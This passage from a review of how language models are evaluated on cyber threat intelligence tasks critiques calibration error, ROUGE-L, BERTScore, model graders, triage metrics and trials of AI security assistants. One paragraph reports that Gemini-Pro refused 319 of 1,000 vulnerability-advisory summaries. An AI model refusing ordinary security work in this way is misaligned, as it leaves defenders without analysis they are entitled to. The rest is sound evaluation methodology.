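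They also checked whether GPT-4o's confidence matched its accuracy. The other two models didn't provide the token probabilities needed for this test. If a model is well calibrated, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right, so security teams could use its confidence to decide which answers need a human check.

The main measure was expected calibration error. It sorts answers into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

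calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in group × |accuracy − confidence|)

A model that gave 100 answers with 90% confidence and got 70 right would have a calibration error of 0.20. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4o's error was 0.16 for attacker names, 0.25 for campaigns and 0.28 for flaws. With errors this large, its confidence is a poor basis for skipping human checks.

Calibration error doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, though Mezzi and colleagues describe the models as overconfident. GPT-4o named the right attacker in 87% of reports, so complete certainty in every answer would have produced an error of only 0.13. If the reported 0.16 covers the same answers, GPT-4o must have been underconfident about some of them. One possible reason is that the researchers multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, which tends to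 give longer names lower confidence.

All three models date from 2024, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the study with newer ones. Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, also found substantial reliability problems, but they argue that the main cause is the threat information itself, which is fragmented, varied and quick to change. If they are right, better models will solve only part of the problem.

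## Word overlap, model graders and what analysts accept

When a model extracts a CVE number or answers a multiple-choice question, a program can compare its answer with the key. A summary of an attack is harder to score, because two good analysts would describe the same attack in different words. Some benchmark builders measure how closely the model's wording matches a reference text. Others have a language model grade the summary, or ask analysts whether they would use it.

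### How the matching scores work

ROUGE-L is a common overlap score in threat intelligence benchmarks. *ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) proposed it as one of four measures for comparing a program's summary with summaries written by people.

ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of words that appear in both texts in the same order. Other words can come in between. The score then combines precision and recall in the usual way:

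precision = LCS / number of words in the model's text

recall = LCS / number of words in the reference

F1 = 2 × LCS / (words in the model's text + words in the reference)

Suppose the reference is "The campaign was carried out by APT28 using spear-phishing links", which has ten words if "spear-phishing" counts as one. Two models each write a ten-word sentence:

| Model's text | LCS | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
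| The campaign was carried out by APT29 using spear-phishing links | 9 | 0.9 |
| Fancy Bear attacked its victims by emailing them malicious URLs | 1 | 0.1 |

The first sentence names the wrong attacker. APT29 is a separate group, which Western governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service, not its military intelligence. The second sentence is correct, since Fancy Bear is another name for APT28, but it shares only the word "by" with the reference.

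BERTScore gives credit for similar meanings as well as identical words. BERT, or a related language model, turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the word and its context. Words used in similar ways get similar vectors. Cosine similarity, which has a maximum of 1, measures how close two vectors are.

precision = average similarity between each word in the model's text and its closest match in the reference

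recall = average similarity between each word in the reference and its closest match in the model's text

F1 again combines the two. BERTScore would give the Fancy Bear sentence a higher score than ROUGE-L does, because "URLs" and "links" mean nearly the same thing. But it could make the APT29 mistake even harder to see. To use invented numbers, if the nine unchanged words each have a similarity of 1, and APT29 and APT28 have a similarity of 0.9 because writers use the two names in much the same way, the sentence with the wrong attacker would score 0.99.

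Neither score gives extra weight to the words that matter most. In this sentence, the one word that states the attribution counts for a tenth of the score, the same as "the".

### The summary that analysts rejected

Chen and colleagues give a real example of a score that conflicts with analysts' judgment. The reference is an article about Water Gamayun, a Russian group that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Management Console, a Windows administration tool. One summary names the group, its aliases and the flaw, and briefly explains the attack. The other also names some of the group's malware, says the group has been active since at least April 2024 and tells readers to install Microsoft's update.

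| | Short summary | Detailed summary |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About 70 words | About 220 words |
| ROUGE-L | 0.342 | 0.306 |
| BERTScore | 0.710 | 0.715 |
| Expert verdict | Sparse, not actionable | Preferred, actionable |

Only ROUGE-L ranked the summaries in the wrong order. BERTScore was 0.005 higher for the one that the analysts preferred, but that difference is too small to be much use.

The detailed summary lost because F1 combines recall with precision. The article has about 260 words, and the published scores imply that the short summary matched roughly 57 of them and the detailed summary roughly 73. The detailed summary therefore had higher recall, at about 0.28 to 0.22. Its precision was much lower, at about 0.34 to 0.79, because most of its words were paraphrase or extra context. A score based on recall alone would have ranked the detailed summary higher, as the analysts did.

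The choice of reference also affects the score. Chen and colleagues compared both summaries with the article itself, so a model could get a perfect score by copying out the whole article. Lin intended ROUGE to compare a model's summary with summaries written by people. If an analyst had written the reference and included the update and the group's history, the detailed summary might well have scored higher on ROUGE-L too.

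Chen and colleagues printed this single pair to illustrate a weakness they already suspected. It shows that ROUGE-L can give the worse summary a higher score, but not how often that happens.

### Benchmarks that use these scores

*CTISum* (Peng, Ding and colleagues, 2024) pairs 1,345 threat reports with reference summaries of about 200 words. Models including GPT-4o and Claude drafted the references, and three experts ranked the drafts and combined the best parts. The main metrics were BERTScore and three versions of ROUGE.

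BART-large, a small model from 2019, was the best summariser on all three versions of ROUGE. It scored 29.0 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, while GPT-4o scored 23.0. But Peng and colleagues had fine-tuned BART-large on the benchmark's training summaries and given GPT-4o no examples. BART-large had therefore learned the length and phrasing of the reference summaries, which raises an overlap score whether or not it makes the summary more useful.

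A smaller version of BART also beat GPT-4o, scoring 26.2. In an example from Peng and colleagues, the smaller BART garbled the name of an attack tool, Greenflash Sundown, as "Green_Sundown" and gave the wrong year for the start of the campaign's activity. An analyst would have to correct both errors, but they barely reduce word overlap.

ROUGE-L and BERTScore also ranked the systems differently. MatchSum, which builds a summary by copying whole sentences from the report, had a higher BERTScore on the validation set than BART-large (83.9 against 71.2) but a lower ROUGE-L score (20.6 against 29.2). Peng and colleagues suggest that MatchSum did well on BERTScore because MatchSum is itself based on BERT. Running BERTScore with different settings for different systems could also explain the result, because its values depend heavily on which model supplies the vectors.

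Peng and colleagues had three analysts compare summaries from BART-large and Longformer, another fine-tuned model. The analysts read the reports and chose the better summary, or called it a tie, for what the paper describes as 80 examples. For coverage of the report, they preferred BART-large in 46.67% of comparisons and Longformer in 20.00%, and the rest were ties. BART-large also scored higher on ROUGE-L.

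The percentages don't fit 80 examples, though, because 46.67% of 80 is 37.3 summaries. All 18 reported percentages are multiples of one fifteenth, so the analysts probably judged only 15 summaries for each task. In that case, BART-large won on coverage by seven to three, and two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time.

No one seems to have published a large study of how well ROUGE-L or BERTScore tracks analysts' ratings of threat reports. Outside security, *Similarity between Units of Natural Language* (2022) describes a program that beat leading summarisers on ROUGE-L with text that didn't resemble a readable summary.

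Stock phrases can also inflate word-overlap scores. *SECURE* (Bhusal, Alam and colleagues, 2024) used ROUGE-L to score summaries of the risks in 1,000 CISA advisories. One reference summary begins "Successful exploitation of this vulnerability could allow an attacker to" and then uses nine more words to say that the attacker could read and write files in other directories. A model that wrote the same opening but finished with "crash the device" would describe the wrong danger and still score 0.625, which is higher than the best average for any of the seven models, 0.54.

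Google's Gemini-Pro had that best average, but it refused 319 of the 1,000 requests because they contained information about vulnerabilities. The researchers probably left the refusals out of the average, because if they had counted them as zero, the other 681 summaries would have needed to average 0.79, far above any other model's score. A security team that chose Gemini-Pro for its score would have received no summary for almost a third of the advisories.

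*CyberBench* (Liu, Shi and Buford, 2024), a set of tests from JPMorgan Chase, also used ROUGE to score summaries, according to Chen and colleagues' list of earlier benchmarks.

### When the metrics disagree about progress

Ji, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *SEvenLLM*, scored the same answers in several ways. They fine-tuned open models on about 85,000 security questions with answers by GPT-4, then tested them in English and Chinese on 28 kinds of task. "Understanding" tasks ask for details such as the tools used in an attack, and "generation" tasks ask for written analysis. These are the results for Llama 2 7B before and after fine-tuning, with GPT-4's grades on a scale up to 100:

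| Task | ROUGE-L | GPT-4's grade |
|---|---|---|
| English understanding | 55.8 → 78.7 | 70.4 → 82.1 |
| English generation | 39.8 → 68.9 | 78.9 → 79.7 |
| Chinese understanding | 52.3 → 84.5 | 65.2 → 80.9 |
| Chinese generation | 81.8 → 88.4 | 67.7 → 77.9 |

After fine-tuning, Llama 2's ROUGE-L score on English generation rose by 29 points, but GPT-4's grade rose by less than one. GPT-4 had also drafted the reference answers, so fine-tuning probably taught Llama 2 to phrase its answers like them. A reader who saw only ROUGE-L would think the model's analysis had improved greatly.

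ROUGE-L also makes the original Llama 2 look twice as good at writing analysis in Chinese as in English, although Meta trained it mostly on English. GPT-4 graded the model's English analysis higher. The difference may come from how the scoring code split the Chinese text into words, but whatever the cause, it is a good reason not to compare ROUGE-L scores across languages.

Chen and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks, including Ji and colleagues', for rewarding word overlap. The criticism is fair for ROUGE-L, but Ji and colleagues also had GPT-4 grade answers and five volunteers rate them for correctness, fluency and how well they followed instructions. Chen and colleagues omit both from their list of the benchmark's metrics.

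### Language models as graders

A model grader is a language model that scores another model's output against written criteria. Unlike ROUGE-L, it can match "Fancy Bear" to "APT28", two names for the same group. It can also grade hundreds of texts in the time an analyst needs for a few. But its grades are useful only if they match what a competent analyst would decide.

GPT-4o graded the narratives in CyberThreat-Eval using the original article and a rubric that describes every score on each of the six criteria. For accuracy, a 2 means significant inaccuracies, a 3 means minor inconsistencies and a 5 means complete accuracy.

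Chen and colleagues calibrated the grader on about 100 articles. Experts read its judgements and explained where they disagreed, and the researchers changed the grader's instructions in response. After two rounds, the grader's judgements matched the experts' more than 95% of the time.

That figure is hard to interpret because Chen and colleagues don't define agreement. It could mean that an expert independently gave the same score, that the two scores were within a point of each other, or that an expert read GPT-4o's score and didn't object. The last is much easier to achieve, since an expert may accept a 4 as reasonable even if they would have given a different score.

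Results from CTISum suggest that 95% agreement between GPT-4o and experts would be surprisingly high if they scored independently, because experts agree with each other far less often. Five experts rated 50 of the reference summaries from 1 to 5. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters, was 0.37. Given how often they used each score, this means two experts chose the same score about 60% of the time. When Peng and colleagues merged 1 with 2 and 4 with 5, kappa rose to 0.61 and agreement to about 84%.

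High agreement is also easier to reach when most texts get the same score. o3-mini's explanations of root causes averaged 4.82 out of 5 for clarity, so at least 82% of those scores must have been 5s. A grader that gave every text a 5 without reading it would match all of those. A statistic that allows for chance agreement, such as kappa, would be more informative.

Chen and colleagues describe one set of about 100 articles and don't mention a separate set for measuring agreement after the changes. If they used the same articles throughout, the 95% agreement shows that they fixed the disagreements they had found, but not how the grader would do on articles that weren't used to tune it.

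A better check would have experts score a new set of texts without seeing the grader's scores. Even then, if the grader's scores matched the experts' on 95 of 100 texts, the 95% confidence interval would be about 89% to 98%. Two experts should also score some of the same texts independently, so that readers can compare the grader's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with each other.

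### Length, style and the source article

People who use model graders often worry that a grader will favor longer answers or text that resembles its own. CyberThreat-Eval gives some evidence about the second worry, because GPT-4o graded four models, including itself. It gave itself the lowest average score on both narrative tasks, so any preference for its own writing was too weak to lift it out of last place. But all four models came from OpenAI, and we can't tell whether a grader from another company would have scored them all lower.

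In SEvenLLM, GPT-4 wrote the training answers, drafted the test answers and graded the results. Experts corrected 17% of the test items, but a fine-tuned model could still gain marks for writing like GPT-4. Scores rose by only 0.8 points on English generation, which suggests that this advantage was small there. Scores on the other three tasks rose by 10 to 16 points, and we don't know how much of that reflects better answers.

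Length is harder to rule out. GPT-4o gave very low scores to one-line profiles of attackers and higher scores to fuller ones. A fair grader would do this, but so would one biased toward long answers. Researchers could test for this bias by padding a short profile with sentences that add nothing. The detailed Water Gamayun summary already contains a sentence that adds almost nothing, the claim that the group's method helps it bypass traditional security measures. If padding raises the grade, the grader is rewarding length. The same test would be worth running on the analysts.

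The rubric itself may be a bigger problem. Under its attribution rule, a model can lose marks for adding background that analysts want, as with the WIRTE profile. The profile criteria for relevance, accuracy and comprehensiveness are also tied to the original article. A text gets full marks for relevance if it "fully aligns with the original article" and for accuracy if it "perfectly reflects the original article".

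The detailed Water Gamayun summary states that the group was already active by April 2024, a date that isn't in the reference article. A grader with only the article can't tell whether the date is correct or invented, so it would penalise useful context if it were strict and accept false details if it were lenient.

GPT-4o may have applied the rubric leniently. When Chen and colleagues added their search agent, which brings in material from other pages, the attribution score rose from 1.14 to 2.15 for GPT-4o's profiles and from 2.97 to 3.39 for o3-mini's. Under a literal reading of the rubric, more outside material should have lowered these scores. But the scores may also have risen because the fuller profiles covered the original article better.

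A fairer rubric would score what the text says about the article separately from what it adds. The grader would also receive the pages the model cited, so it could check whether they support the additions. For Water Gamayun, a cited and correct start date would earn credit, an uncited one would earn none, and a wrong one would lose marks.

### Three analysts accept or reject

In *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting*, Meng, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked analysts what they want as part of a study of CyberTeam, a benchmark with 30 tasks that range from naming an attacker to recommending a response. CyberTeam guides models through each task in fixed steps, such as looking up relevant advisories and summarising them.

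Most of the evaluation is automatic, and nine of the 30 tasks use BERTScore. In one of these, the model has to put the events of an attack in order. BERTScore is a poor choice for that because it matches each word with its closest counterpart anywhere in the reference. A timeline with two events the wrong way round could score almost as well as a correct one. The formula that Meng and colleagues print also averages only over the words in the model's answer, so a short answer would lose no points for leaving events out.

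Three security analysts also judged the output of five models on 15 of the tasks, marking each answer "accept" or "reject". When the task was to reconstruct the order of events, they accepted 73.6% of GPT-5.1's answers and 53.2% of those from Lily, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in cybersecurity.

Two other tasks show how acceptance can differ from an automatic score. One is to recommend a playbook, a set of steps for responding to a type of attack. The other is to suggest a tool for fixing a flaw. The automatic score for both is Hit@10, the share of cases in which at least one right answer appears among the model's top ten. All figures are percentages:

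| Model | Playbook, Hit@10 | Playbook, accepted | Tool, Hit@10 | Tool, accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 92.7 | 93.4 | 98.2 | 84.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 91.8 | 88.4 | 93.2 | 78.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.7 | 76.3 | 82.1 | 66.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 79.3 | 78.1 | 83.6 | 61.2 |
| Lily 7B | 67.2 | 79.2 | 69.1 | 71.4 |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 came first and second on every measure. Lily came last on both automatic scores but third with the analysts on both tasks. A company choosing a small model to run on its own computers might reject Lily or buy it, depending on whether it relied on the automatic scores or the analysts' judgments.

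For tools, the analysts accepted the four larger models' answers less often than you would expect from Hit@10. This makes sense, because a list with one suitable tool and nine unsuitable ones counts as a hit but leaves the analyst to find the suitable one.

The analysts accepted 79.2% of Lily's playbooks, although a right answer appeared in only 67.2% of cases. If both figures cover the same outputs, at least 12% of all the playbooks were misses according to the answer key, yet the analysts accepted them. Either the key omitted some good playbooks or the analysts accepted some bad ones. These explanations have opposite implications for whether to trust Lily, and the published figures don't show which is right.

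Meng and colleagues don't report how many outputs the analysts judged, so some of these gaps could also be due to chance.

### How much the analysts disagreed

Meng and colleagues report each acceptance rate with a standard deviation across the three analysts. The largest was 11.4 points, for Lily on malware identification, where acceptance averaged 52.9%. Individual rates of about 42%, 53% and 64% would give that spread, so a company's view of the model could depend on which analyst it asked. For GPT-5.1 on the same task, the standard deviation was 0.9 points.

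Averaged over the five models, the analysts' rates differed most on the order of events, by 4.5 points, and least on playbooks, by 2.2. Meng and colleagues say that disagreement was higher on tasks that combine several steps of reasoning, such as severity scoring. In their figures, however, severity scoring ranks eighth of the 15 tasks for disagreement.

These standard deviations measure how much stricter one analyst was than another, and they can be low even when analysts disagree about individual outputs. Suppose three analysts each accept 80 outputs out of 100, but each rejects a different 20. Their acceptance rates are identical, so the standard deviation is zero, yet all three agree on only 40 outputs. To show this kind of disagreement, Meng and colleagues would need to report how often the analysts made the same decision about the same output, or a kappa based on those decisions.

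Acceptance is closer to real use than ROUGE-L because analysts make much the same decision at work. It can reflect problems that word overlap can't, such as a summary being too vague to act on. But the analysts in this study were judging outputs for researchers, and their bad choices had no effect on a network. The acceptance rate also doesn't include the time they spent checking outputs or the work of correcting them before use.

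An analyst can also accept a summary that is wrong. If a well-written summary blames APT29 for an attack by APT28, a busy analyst may accept it, and the study would count it as a success. The mistake would be discovered only later, perhaps after a customer had spent a day searching its network for the wrong group's malware.

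## Triage errors, analyst time and incidents resolved

The results that matter to a security team are threats missed, hours spent and incidents resolved. CyberThreat-Eval's triage scores are enough to count the missed threats. Other studies have measured how much time people who do security work spend and how many incidents they resolve.

### From triage rates to counts

Each model triaged the 488 articles twice, once from short descriptions and once from the full text. Chen and colleagues report precision and recall but not how many articles the analysts accepted. We can infer from these figures that the analysts almost certainly accepted 99 articles and rejected 389. On the descriptions, GPT-4o's recall was 0.9899 and o3-mini's was 0.9091, which match 98/99 and 90/99. All eight published recall figures fit a whole number out of 99, and the precision figures then give whole numbers too.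 The total can't be 198, because GPT-4o would then have accepted 546 articles, more than the 488 it triaged.

| How the queue is sorted | Articles left to read | Irrelevant articles among them | Relevant articles missed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 488 | 389 | 0 | 20% |
| Reject everything | 0 | 0 | 99 | 80% |
| GPT-4o, descriptions | 273 | 175 | 1 | 64% |
| o3-mini, descriptions | 226 | 136 | 9 | 70% |
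| GPT-4o, full articles | 326 | 227 | 0 | 53% |

Rejecting every article gives the highest accuracy in the table, 80%, because four out of five articles are irrelevant, but it misses every threat. GPT-4o, using the descriptions, has an accuracy of only 64% and a precision of 36%, but it misses only one relevant article and cuts the reading by 44%.

Chen and colleagues warn that accepting so many irrelevant articles "may increase analysts workload". Analysts would have more to read than with a perfect filter, but 215 fewer articles than if they sorted the whole queue themselves.

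GPT-4o's filtering saves less time than it seems to, because analysts can reject an irrelevant article quickly but need hours to analyse a real incident. Suppose, with invented numbers, that rejecting an article takes two minutes and analysing an incident takes three hours. The filtering would save about seven hours, but analysing the 98 relevant articles it accepted would still take almost 300 hours.

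### What a missed threat costs

From the descriptions, o3-mini gives analysts 39 fewer irrelevant articles than GPT-4o but misses eight more relevant ones. Which model is better depends on how much a miss costs. If we measure cost in needless readings, and one missed threat costs as much as c of them, then

GPT-4o's cost = 175 + c

o3-mini's cost = 136 + 9c

The two models are equally good when one missed threat is as bad as c = 39/8, or about 4.9, needless readings. GPT-4o is the better choice if a missed threat is worse than that, and o3-mini is better if it is less bad. The usual metrics don't include c, and they don't all rank the models the same way. GPT-4o has higher recall, while o3-mini has higher precision, accuracy and F1 (0.55 to 0.53).

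Reading five irrelevant articles might take ten minutes, and missing a serious attack does far more harm than losing that time. But some misses do almost no harm. A website defacement may interest few customers, and if a model rejects one story about a big attack, it will probably receive ten more. Chen and colleagues don't report which articles the models missed, so we can't tell whether the nine that o3-mini missed were important.

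Given full articles instead of descriptions, GPT-4o caught the one relevant article it had missed but accepted 52 more irrelevant ones, so the extra text is worth using only if c is above 52. Given only descriptions, each fine-tuned model accepted more irrelevant articles than plain GPT-4o and missed two relevant ones, so the fine-tuned models are worse at any value of c.

A single miss among 99 relevant articles also gives only a rough estimate of GPT-4o's miss rate. If those articles are a fair sample, the long-run rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 5.5%.

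A threat can also be missed if a model accepts it but gives it a low priority. The models chose the same priority as the analysts for 55% to 60% of articles. GPT-4o's figures fit 56 right answers out of 99, with the 43 wrong ones off by a total of 50 steps on the five-step scale. Chen and colleagues describe the deviation as signed, which means that errors in opposite directions cancel out. If so, nearly all of GPT-4o's errors were in the same direction, probably rating articles as less urgent than the analysts did, since higher numbers mean lower priority. They may instead have averaged the sizes of the errors regardless of direction, which would be less worrying.

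Some evaluators now report price and time as well as scores. In *Choose your fighter*, Bianco (2026) tested 66 combinations of model and reasoning setting for the security company Cisco Talos. The models had to examine about 80,000 log records and judge whether they came from a real network or a simulation. Bianco measured the price and time of each usable result. Bianco also measured how far the worst run fell below the median, because an unexpectedly bad answer can lead a team to miss an attack. Paying for more reasoning often didn't improve the score.

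The records were always simulated, so a model that called every dataset fake would have scored 100. A triage test scored only by recall has the same flaw, because a model that flags every alert gets a perfect score.

### Tweets, articles and alerts

Chen and colleagues also cite a much better triage result. Shafee and colleagues (2024) found that chatbots could identify threat-related tweets with an F1 of up to 0.94, and Palmieri and colleagues relied on this figure.

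Both tasks count as triage because they sort a stream of text so that people can ignore most of it. In the tweet task, a post only has to be about a threat. In CyberThreat-Eval, an article must also contain enough about the attack and its target to be worth an analyst's time, so an opinion column about ransomware might not qualify even though it is about a threat.

F1 also depends on the proportion of items that are relevant. GPT-4o accepted 99% of the relevant articles and 45% of the irrelevant ones. If half the articles had been relevant instead of a fifth, the same acceptance rates would have given an F1 of 0.81 instead of 0.53. Two F1 scores can therefore differ because of the mix of items, as well as because of the models or the difficulty of the task.

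In a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's own systems, triage usually means deciding whether an alert is a real attack or a false alarm. Most studies of analysts working with AI come from SOCs, so their results may not apply to threat intelligence, which involves more reading and fewer yes-or-no decisions.

### Trials of AI assistants

When a model filters the queue, it replaces the analyst for that step, because nobody reads what it rejects. A model can also assist an analyst who still makes every decision. Palmieri and colleagues conclude that it is safest for now to have models support collection and triage while analysts remain responsible for verification and reporting. To measure how much an assistant helps, researchers need to compare people who have it with people who don't.

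Microsoft has run several such trials of its own products. In *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security*, Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024) gave 147 security professionals tasks based on simulated attacks, including ransomware and an email fraud. All used Microsoft's Defender software, and a random half also had the company's AI assistant, Security Copilot.

The professionals with Copilot scored 9.74 out of 15 on multiple-choice questions about the attacks, compared with 9.07 for the others. After adjusting for accuracy, Edelman and colleagues estimate that Copilot users finished 23% faster. Copilot users wrote incident summaries 46% faster but took 26% longer to choose a response, possibly because this task was short and Copilot often took more than 20 seconds to open.

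Copilot users' summaries also contained more of the 15 facts experts considered important, 6.95 on average compared with 4.67. But these users could paste in Copilot's summary unchanged, and the language model that graded the summaries had no instructions to look for unsupported claims. A summary with seven correct facts and three invented ones could have scored the same as one with only the seven correct facts.

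The trial probably overstates how much Copilot would help in a real SOC, because the professionals had none of their usual tools. It compared Copilot with Defender alone, and an experienced analyst might have closed much of the gap with a favourite script or search tool.

Edelman and colleagues also tested 149 novices, who gained more from Copilot than the professionals did. Novices with Copilot answered 35% more questions correctly than those without it, and their average of 9.67 was almost as high as that of professionals with Copilot. The summary scores are harder to believe, because novices without Copilot included 5.89 of the key facts, more than professionals without it. Either the marking changed between the two rounds or the number of facts is a poor measure of skill.

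The novices who used Copilot thought it had saved them 38 minutes on average, but the group without it took only about five minutes longer. Some of that group gave up early, which narrowed the gap, but Edelman and colleagues still call the 38-minute figure a sharp overestimate. The result is a good reason to be careful with any study that relies on people's own estimates of time saved.

A trial by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, found larger time savings. According to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025), 148 participants investigated two simulated alerts, either by hand or with an AI agent from Dropzone AI. The AI group finished 45% faster on the first alert and 61% faster on the second. It was also more accurate, scoring 97% compared with the manual group's 86% on the first alert, and 85% compared with 81% on the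 second.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *New CSA Study Finds AI Improves Analyst Accuracy, Speed, and Consistency* (2025) reports a 22% to 29% improvement in accuracy, but the published scores show gains of 11 and 4 percentage points, or 13% and 5% in relative terms. The larger numbers may come from a different measure.

The same announcement describes the report as joint work by the association and Dropzone AI, while IT Brief UK published a statement that the company supported the project but didn't influence the content. The study used only two alerts, both escalated so that a person could confirm an attack. If both attacks were real, the trial couldn't show whether the agent makes people more likely to raise false alarms.

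### What analysts do when the AI is wrong

Researchers can plant mistakes in an assistant's output to see how analysts react. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) did this in another Microsoft trial of a Microsoft product, an agent that classifies emails reported by employees as malicious or not. In the trial, 167 outside security analysts each sorted 25 emails. One group had no help. A second saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation for each email, with the emails it flagged as malicious at the front of the queue. A third got the emails in the same order but didn't know that an agent was involved.

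The headline result is that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. Bono calculated this figure by assuming that the agent closes every email it judges harmless, as the product does, so that analysts see only the rest. No analyst in the trial worked this way. Only 11 of the 93 emails were malicious, and the agent had classified all 93 correctly. An analyst who reads only those 11 will encounter malicious emails more than eight times as often as one who reads all 93, even if the agent's explanations are useless.

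Bono attributes 83% of the gain to this filtering and 17% to the verdicts and explanations. With a less accurate agent and more malicious emails, the gain falls to a factor of 3.1. Most of this still large gain comes from replacing analysts on part of the queue rather than helping them judge emails better.

Because the agent had made no mistakes on these emails, Bono created some by changing its verdicts and explanations. The table shows how often analysts gave the same answer as the agent:

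| Agent's verdict | Analysts who didn't see it | Analysts who saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 82% | 88% |
| Malicious, wrong | 48% | 54% |
| Harmless, correct | 65% | 86% |
| Harmless, wrong | 17% | 46% |

The "malicious" verdicts had no statistically significant effect on analysts' decisions, but the "harmless" verdicts had a large one. Correct "harmless" verdicts helped, but when they were wrong, analysts missed 46% of the malicious emails instead of 17%. Over-reliance of this kind is also a central concern among the 25 SOC practitioners studied in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026).

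When the agent wrongly judged malicious emails harmless, analysts who saw its verdict still caught 54% of them, and analysts who didn't see it caught 83%. If the agent closes these emails automatically, analysts catch none. Bono concludes that there is little point in showing analysts the emails the agent considers harmless, since they will mostly agree with it. But a team with time to check some of those emails would do better to hide the verdict than to skip the check.

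The 83% is probably too optimistic for real use, because the planted mistakes were emails that the agent had correctly recognised as malicious. Malicious emails that the agent misclassifies are likely to be harder for people to recognise too.

Because misses do more harm than false alarms, the trial also based part of the analysts' pay on a score that gave four points for identifying a malicious email and one for identifying a harmless one. If a threat intelligence team counted one missed article as equal to four needless readings, o3-mini would do better than GPT-4o on CyberThreat-Eval, with a weighted error total of 172 against 179. If the team counted it as equal to five, GPT-4o would do slightly better, with 180 against 181.

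### Resolution times in live operations

Trials use invented incidents or a small set of real ones, and participants know they are being tested. Microsoft has also studied data from live operations. In *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, Bono, Grana and Xu (2024) found that adopting generative AI was associated with a 30% shorter average time to resolve a security incident. The result held when they varied several modelling decisions.

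Nobody assigned the AI assistant at random, and an organisation that buys one may also be hiring staff or replacing other software. The researchers acknowledge that factors they couldn't observe make it hard to show that the AI caused the improvement.

A team can also shorten its resolution time by wrongly closing real attacks as false alarms. One check is to count how many closed incidents the team later reopens, though this misses attacks that nobody ever recognises. *Generative AI in Live Operations* (Bono, Grana and colleagues, 2025) found that adopting generative AI was associated with a lower probability that an incident would be reopened. That makes it less likely that teams were simply closing incidents too early, but unobserved factors could explain this result too.

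### Inside one security team

Studies of everyday use show which parts of their work analysts give to a model. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) covers 3,090 questions that 45 analysts asked a language model over ten months, or about seven per analyst per month. The analysts mostly used the model to make sense of evidence and add context.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that did much more, looking up the evidence for an alert and drafting a report. The researchers built it during a 14-month study in which two of them worked as analysts in a university's SOC. For the last four months, they offered it to experienced colleagues, six of whom used it on 108 alerts. The US National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research funded the work, so no vendor was involved, but the researchers were evaluating their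 own software.

The analysts reused some or all of the draft's text in 91% of their final reports, but they agreed with its verdict in 67% of cases and kept its recommendation in 69%. Someone who measured only text reuse would therefore overestimate how much the analysts trusted the assistant's judgement.

Many of the disagreements arose because the analysts had local knowledge that the assistant lacked. The assistant called 40 alerts uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 involved the same kind of network tunnel, which looks suspicious on its own but is normal at a university where students run their own devices. That fact was not in any tool the assistant could search.

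In the first four weeks, analysts ran only 1.4% of tickets through the assistant. The researchers then added screenshots of the pages where it had found its evidence, and in the last four weeks analysts used it for 47.9%. They had been unwilling to rely on text that a model might have invented, even when it was correct. The researchers made other changes too, so the screenshots may not explain the whole increase. Checking a draft takes time that a score for the draft doesn't include.

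Banstola and colleagues estimate that the assistant saved its three main users 30% to 50% of their time. They measured how long tickets took with it, but for work without it they had only the analysts' own estimates:

| Analyst | Median time with the assistant | Analyst's estimate without it |
|---|---|---|
| A2 | 9.9 minutes | 10 to 20 minutes |
| A3 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes, up to an hour for a new kind of alert |
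| A5 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes for a routine alert, 20 to 30 for a complex one |

If A5 mostly used the assistant on routine alerts, the assistant made the work slower. The measured times include interruptions, which makes the assistant look worse than it was. But the analysts chose which alerts to give it, and may have picked ones they expected it to handle well. All three analysts said it saved them time. So did the novices in Microsoft's trial, who overestimated the saving about sevenfold.

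We can't tell from the study how many attacks the analysts missed. The assistant classified seven alerts as malicious that analysts closed as harmless. Banstola and colleagues consider one of these a clear mistake by the assistant and the other six judgement calls. The assistant classified 38 alerts as harmless, and no analyst judged any of them to be an attack.

All 38 may have been harmless, since most alerts are. But in Bono's trial, seeing a wrong "harmless" verdict made analysts much more likely to miss a malicious email, and here nobody checked the alerts independently. Banstola and colleagues suggest hiring outside analysts to redo some of the tickets, and those 38 would be the best ones to start with.

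## Prompts, answer extraction and scoring rules

Most of the model scores above came from a program that sent the model a question, read its reply and marked it. In September 2026, Berriche and colleagues published an audit of these programs for eight cybersecurity benchmarks. They tested ten models on 23 tasks, first using the released instructions and code as far as possible, then using a common set of corrected settings.

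In their audit of eight benchmarks, Berriche and colleagues found 15 kinds of fault, and every benchmark had at least two. Poor documentation made the faults harder to avoid. For each benchmark, they looked up nine settings, such as the exact prompt and the rule for unreadable replies. Of the 72 settings in total, the documentation left out 36 and contradicted the released code on another eight. *MEQA* (2025), an earlier review that used a language model to rate cybersecurity benchmarks, gave most of them high marks for reproducibility but low marks for reliability. The audit suggests the marks for reproducibility were too generous.

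Other fields have the same problem. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Meta's LLaMA 65B, which scored 63.7 on the general-knowledge test MMLU in one report and 48.8 in another. The two evaluators used different testing software.

### A score as the result of five steps

Berriche and colleagues write a benchmark score as a chain of operations:

score = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

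The formula works from the inside out:

- D is the dataset, which contains the questions and the answer key.
- P is the prompt, which turns each question into instructions for the model.
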